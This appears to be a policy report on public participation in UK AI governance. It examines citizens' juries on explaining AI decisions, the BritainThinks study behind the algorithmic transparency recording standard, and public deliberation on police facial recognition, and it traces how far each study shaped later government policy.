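Critics often say that public participation takes people's time and changes nothing. In its 2023 review, the Ada Lovelace Institute warned against tick-box exercises that approve a decision already made, and against "participation washing", in which public involvement is only a token. People who have seen this have little reason to trust the next researcher. The risk is greater for marginalised groups, because researchers who want to hear from a small community may keep returning to the same people and charities.

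The O'Keeffe study responded to this problem in several ways. Participants could choose how they were paid. The community researchers shared decisions about recruitment, workshops, venues and catering, and the Institute recognised them as co-authors. In March 2025 the team presented its findings to participants at an online workshop and invited objections. Participants asked for more emphasis on environmental harm, and the team used their feedback in the final version.

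*PEAs in Pods*, a project funded by a UK research council, trained researchers instead. It aims to help universities and businesses plan AI research with communities, including people in deprived areas, older people, people who have been homeless and ethnically diverse communities. According to the project's *Evaluation of PEAS project* (2026), its first trainees attended four afternoon sessions on community-engaged research in April and May 2023. Training like this could spare communities from teaching each new research team how to work with them.

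Paying participants and designing research with them makes it fairer to them, but does not oblige a government or company to act on the results. O'Keeffe acknowledges that people in Brixton have very little power over how AI develops, whatever they decide about its use in art.

Another criticism is that research with a marginalised group can treat its members as sharing a single view. The institutes accept that broad ethnic categories carry this risk. In the workshops, many of the Brixton participants came from long-established Black communities, and the whole group opposed the use of AI to diagnose mental illness. In the national survey, however, Black respondents were more likely than average to see mental health chatbots as beneficial. A chatbot that offers support is different from a system that makes a diagnosis, but neither result should be presented as the view of Black people in general.

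The results differed by place. The Brixton group decided that AI should not be used to make art, while some artists and musicians in Southampton already used it in their work. Small groups can also silence people. O'Keeffe observed that some participants associated fear of AI with ignorance, which occasionally kept others' worries from being heard.

### Groups still thinly covered

People who are completely offline remain hard to reach, and the surveys have interviewed too few of them to compare subgroups. The institutes did not recruit extra disabled people for their 2024 survey, and only about 12 disabled people took part in the workshops. People with insecure immigration status appear mainly in the Belfast group.

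The workshops also included few people over 55 and few men from poorer backgrounds, and nobody in the Belfast group identified as LGBTQIA+. Religion was central to how many participants, especially some Muslims, understood the public good, but this was not developed when AI was discussed in the final workshops. O'Keeffe suggests that such conversations would need more structure and involvement from faith communities.

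Children are missing from the national surveys, which start at age 16 or 18. The Ada Lovelace Institute found one study with children aged 7 to 11 in Scotland. The children wanted a say over the data others collect about them, and thought anyone building an AI system with that data should first talk to children of different ages and backgrounds.

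## Deliberative studies and what policy did with them

In a deliberative study, a small recruited group hears evidence, discusses it and reaches conclusions, usually for an organisation that has a decision to make. According to the roadmap, such groups would produce informed views, but it included less about what happens to those views afterwards.

### The steps, and where they fail

Most deliberative studies have five steps:

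1. The organisers recruit a few dozen people, often matching the population on age, gender, ethnicity and education, and pay them for their time. People who are interested in the subject, or who have a week free, are more likely to apply.
2. Experts present evidence. The organisers choose and brief the experts, so they can tilt the result without anyone saying anything false.
3. Participants discuss what they have heard, with the help of facilitators. Confident speakers can still dominate.
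4. The group votes or writes recommendations. A badly framed question can rule out the answer that participants would have preferred.
5. The organisation that commissioned the study responds. It may accept only the recommendations it already agreed with, or not reply at all.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how much a study influenced that response. A citation shows only that an official knew of the study. A changed text is better evidence, for example when officials add a category to a form because participants asked for it. Outsiders can rarely prove that a study led a government to do something it would not otherwise have done, because governments seldom publish what they had planned beforehand.

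A policy can also match a recommendation for other reasons. A court may have forced the change, or campaigners and regulators may have wanted it for years. The match is stronger evidence of influence when the recommendation was specific and nobody else was making it.

### Citizens' juries on explaining AI decisions

In 2018 the government asked the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, and The Alan Turing Institute to write guidance on explaining AI decisions to the people affected. To inform the guidance, the ICO and a patient safety research centre at the University of Manchester commissioned two citizens' juries, which met for five days each in February 2019. *Project explAIn* (ICO, 2019) describes the juries' design, and *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) gives the full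 results.

The organisers advertised mainly on a job website and received 451 applications. They chose 36 people for two juries of 18, in Manchester and Coventry, and paid each person £500 plus expenses. The jurors roughly matched the population of England on age, gender and ethnicity, and their mix of views on automated decisions was similar to that in an earlier RSA survey.

One expert argued for putting accuracy first and another for putting explanations first. Others covered the law and the trade-off between the two. The jurors then considered four scenarios. In each, an organisation had to choose between three imaginary AI systems. System A was the least accurate, but people could trace its reasoning from start to end. System B showed which factors mattered but not how. System C was the most accurate and gave no explanation. The table shows how the 36 jurors voted.

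| Scenario | A: 75% accurate, full explanation | B: 85% accurate, partial explanation | C: 95% accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to transplant patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the two health scenarios, jurors wanted a fast and correct answer, and some pointed out that patients could not change the medical facts behind it. They saw more use for explanations outside health, because an explanation could show a rejected applicant what to improve or help reveal bias. Some jurors doubted that AI could judge whether somebody would reoffend at all.

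The kidney scenario shows how much people's support for explanations depends on what they must give up to get them. Thirteen jurors thought it at least fairly important for a patient to receive an explanation, but only three voted for a system that provided one. At the end of the week, no juror concluded that AI decisions should come with an explanation in every context. Most respondents to the institutes' 2024 survey did want one every time, but they had no figures on the trade-off.

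However, the accuracy figures given to the juries may have made the choice too easy. System A makes five times as many mistakes as system C, or 20 more for every 100 patients. The organisers chose these levels to give jurors a clear choice, not to reflect how real systems perform. If the most accurate system had been right 95% of the time and the explainable one 93%, more jurors might have chosen the explainable one. The ICO also acknowledged that the trade-off could be a false dichotomy, since there are ways to explain even very accurate systems.

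In May 2020, the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute published guidance on explaining decisions made with AI (ICO, *Reflecting on the first year of the 'Explaining decisions made with AI'*). One part of it, *What are the contextual factors?*, tells organisations to consider five factors when explaining a decision: the sector, the impact on the person, the type of data, the urgency and the audience. The ICO attributes these factors to its research, "particularly with members of the public".

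Most of the five factors can be traced to the juries. Jurors treated healthcare differently from criminal justice, cared about speed in stroke diagnosis and distinguished facts that people can change from facts they cannot. The audience factor came more from three discussions that the ICO and the Turing held with industry, where participants argued that a doctor may need an explanation more than the patient does. The juries therefore met the second test of influence, a change in the text, although the industry discussions also contributed to it.

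The guidance only partly followed the health votes. It doesn't state that hospitals can omit explanations if a system is accurate enough. For medical decisions, it suggests prioritising what the result means for the patient and how the organisation has checked that the system is safe. This departure seems sensible, because the jurors had only considered explanations of a system's reasoning. The guidance describes good practice, so an organisation could read it without changing what it does.

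### The algorithmic transparency standard

The second case began in September 2020, when the government promised to look into ways to be more open about the algorithms public bodies use. The Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), then part of the Cabinet Office, asked outside experts and civil servants what information to publish. It then worked with the CDEI and the research company BritainThinks to find out what the public wanted.

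BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021) reports a study that recruited 36 people from across the UK, 32 of whom completed it. Participants met online over about three weeks in April and May 2021 to discuss algorithms in parking, recruitment and policing. Twelve had recent experience of one of these, such as a video job interview. In the last phase, participants designed examples of what a public body should disclose.

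Participants knew almost nothing at first about algorithms in the public sector, apart from a few who remembered the one used for A-level grades in 2020. They wanted public bodies to make all the information available somewhere, but did not expect to read it themselves unless something went wrong. They assumed journalists and researchers would check it on their behalf.

They therefore divided the information into two tiers. The first covered what the algorithm does, why the organisation uses it, and how to find out more or ask a question, including offline. For higher-risk uses, participants wanted organisations to give this information directly to the people affected, for example in a letter or on a sign. The second tier added details such as the data, human oversight, risks and commercial suppliers, for anyone who looked for them.

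CDDO published the first version of the standard, now called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, in November 2021. CDDO's *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard?* (2021) credited the study with recommending two tiers. An official who worked on the standard confirmed in the Open Government Partnership's *Strengthening Algorithmic Transparency in the United Kingdom* that CDDO had implemented this recommendation. Public bodies fill in a template with a short, simple explanation, followed by a more detailed section for experts.

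The standard kept the two tiers but changed how the first one reaches people. Public bodies publish both tiers on GOV.UK, where people have to look for them. BritainThinks had warned that simply making information available was unlikely to do much for public knowledge or trust, because few people would know to look for it. Letters and signs would have had a better chance of improving either.

Participants also raised data privacy, which was not on the researchers' list of topics. Privacy did not get its own category, although the template's section on data covers sharing agreements and who has access.

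The study clearly changed the text of the standard, but it did not lead to the decision to have one. The government had promised a standard seven months before the fieldwork, and bodies including The Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute had also called for more transparency.

Departments were slow to use the standard. According to Computer Weekly, only eight of the 32 organisations that answered a National Audit Office survey said they always or usually complied, and by March 2024 the government had published seven records. By early 2025 there were 33, and MPs on the Public Accounts Committee complained that too few departments were reporting, according to The Stack's *UK gov's AI ambitions at odds with creaking legacy kit*.

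The UK government announced in February 2024 that it would make its algorithmic transparency standard mandatory. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) followed that December. The requirement covers departments and those arm's-length bodies, such as agencies, that deliver services or deal directly with the public.

The number of records then rose quickly, reaching 59 in May 2025, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), and 125 in 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI site.

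The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* says that by the end of 2025 departments had met the target of publishing records for every tool within the rules that they had identified by March 2025. The target excluded arm's-length bodies, tools that departments had overlooked and anything they introduced later. Since departments compile the list themselves, the number of records can't show how many tools are missing.

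The requirement is a government policy, not a law. According to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments*, officials enforce it partly through spending controls, which apply when a team requests a budget for a tool. A tool that needs no new money might not face that check. In March 2026, the Government Digital Service evaluated how well the records increase public understanding and trust. Almost five years earlier, participants had doubted that published information would do so by itself.

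### Police facial recognition

Facial recognition software compares a face in an image with a database of photographs. Police use it live to look for people in a crowd, and after an event to identify someone from a recording.

In 2019 the Ada Lovelace Institute surveyed 4,109 adults for *Beyond face value*, its report on facial recognition. It found that 70% thought the police should be allowed to use the technology in criminal investigations, but 55% wanted the government to limit police use to specific circumstances. It also found that 46% wanted to be able to opt out, rising to 56% among people from minority ethnic groups. The survey suggested that people wanted limits more than a ban, but it could not show which limits they would choose after learning more.

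The Institute then set up the Citizens' Biometrics Council, 50 members of the public who met during 2020. They discussed what was acceptable in the use of biometrics (technologies that identify or analyse people by their physical features or behaviour), rather than choosing between fixed options as the jurors in Manchester and Coventry had. Their 30 recommendations, published in 2021, called for more comprehensive law, an independent body with real authority, and minimum standards for how organisations design and use the technology.

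The Institute also commissioned a legal review from the barrister Matthew Ryder, who in 2022 recommended a new statute and a binding code of practice. He wanted the police to suspend live facial recognition until a code was in place.

The government first moved in the opposite direction, with a 2022 data protection bill that would have abolished the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of these technologies. The bill ran out of time before the 2024 election.

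In January 2025 the Home Office, the department responsible for policing in England and Wales, ran its own survey of public attitudes. It released the results that December, along with guidance and a consultation on a new legal framework, according to techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use* (2025). The department's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) invited responses from professional bodies, interested groups and the wider public until 12 February 2026.

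An open consultation mostly attracts people who already care about the subject. Neither a consultation nor a survey gives time for people with no particular interest in policing to hear from both the police and their critics.

Others pressed for strict rules while the Home Office considered its answer. In *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation*, Webster (2026) called for a "meaningful regulatory regime". Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reported that digital rights groups sent the Home Office a joint letter in June listing the human rights protections they considered the minimum.

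The Home Office had promised a response within 12 weeks. It published *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) on 4 November, almost nine months after the consultation closed. Its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new laws and an independent watchdog for police use of current and future technologies.

The government plans to put rules on facial recognition in the Police Reform Bill, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). The rules would cover law enforcement and limited safeguarding uses in England and Wales. The commissioner supported the plan but wanted lawmakers to define the safeguards. The table compares the plan with the earlier recommendations.

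| Recommendation | Who made it | Government position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More comprehensive law on biometrics | The Council and Ryder | Proposed for law enforcement and limited safeguarding uses; a separate code planned for businesses |
| A strong independent body | The Council | A watchdog planned for police use |
| Minimum standards for design and use | The Council | Safeguards promised, but the commissioner wants more detail |
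| No live facial recognition until a binding code exists | Ryder | Not adopted; police have continued to use it |

The Council got much of what it asked for on policing, at least as a proposal, and less on private companies. This is weak evidence that it changed the government's mind, because its main recommendations were general and many other people shared them. In 2020 the Court of Appeal also ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. That ruling gave ministers a reason to legislate regardless of public opinion.

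The Council may have helped to keep a new law under discussion while the government showed little interest. Ryder recommended a suspension, which would have restricted the police more in the meantime than any other recommendation, but the government did not take it up.

### Mandate and steering

Critics object that nobody elected the participants in these studies, and that 36 or 50 people cannot speak for a country. The explanation juries show how much the results from such small groups can differ. In the recruitment scenario, the Manchester jurors split evenly, with six votes for each system, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose system B. Both juries had the same evidence and facilitators. If only one jury had been commissioned, the result would have depended on the city.

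People who run juries reply that they are not trying to measure opinion. The ICO chose juries over surveys and focus groups because it wanted people to explore a complicated subject in depth. Van der Veer and colleagues see the method as most useful for questions where values conflict, and think jurors can answer them once they know the evidence. On this view, the reasons matter more than the vote count, and the final decision stays with the people accountable for it.

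Limiting a jury to advice is a good answer to the complaint about mandate, but it lets the organisation that commissioned the jury adopt the recommendations it finds convenient and ignore the rest. Requiring the organisation to publish its reasons for rejecting a recommendation would make that harder, without giving the jury any power to decide.

The second objection, that organisers can steer a group by choosing its evidence, is harder to answer. In the two health scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and from someone who supports stroke patients. In the other two, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, but not from a rejected applicant or an offender. The ICO admitted that its questions may have led jurors to think about the majority who receive a correct decision rather than the minority who receive a wrong one. People from industry who saw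 the results wondered whether jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined being misdiagnosed.

The organisers had tried to prevent this kind of bias. Three people with no stake in the result reviewed the scenarios, presentations and questions, and the researchers who analysed the discussions had no part in designing or running the juries. These checks did not remove every imbalance, but the organisers also published the materials, so anyone who suspects that the 20-point gap in accuracy decided the health votes can repeat the jury with a smaller gap.
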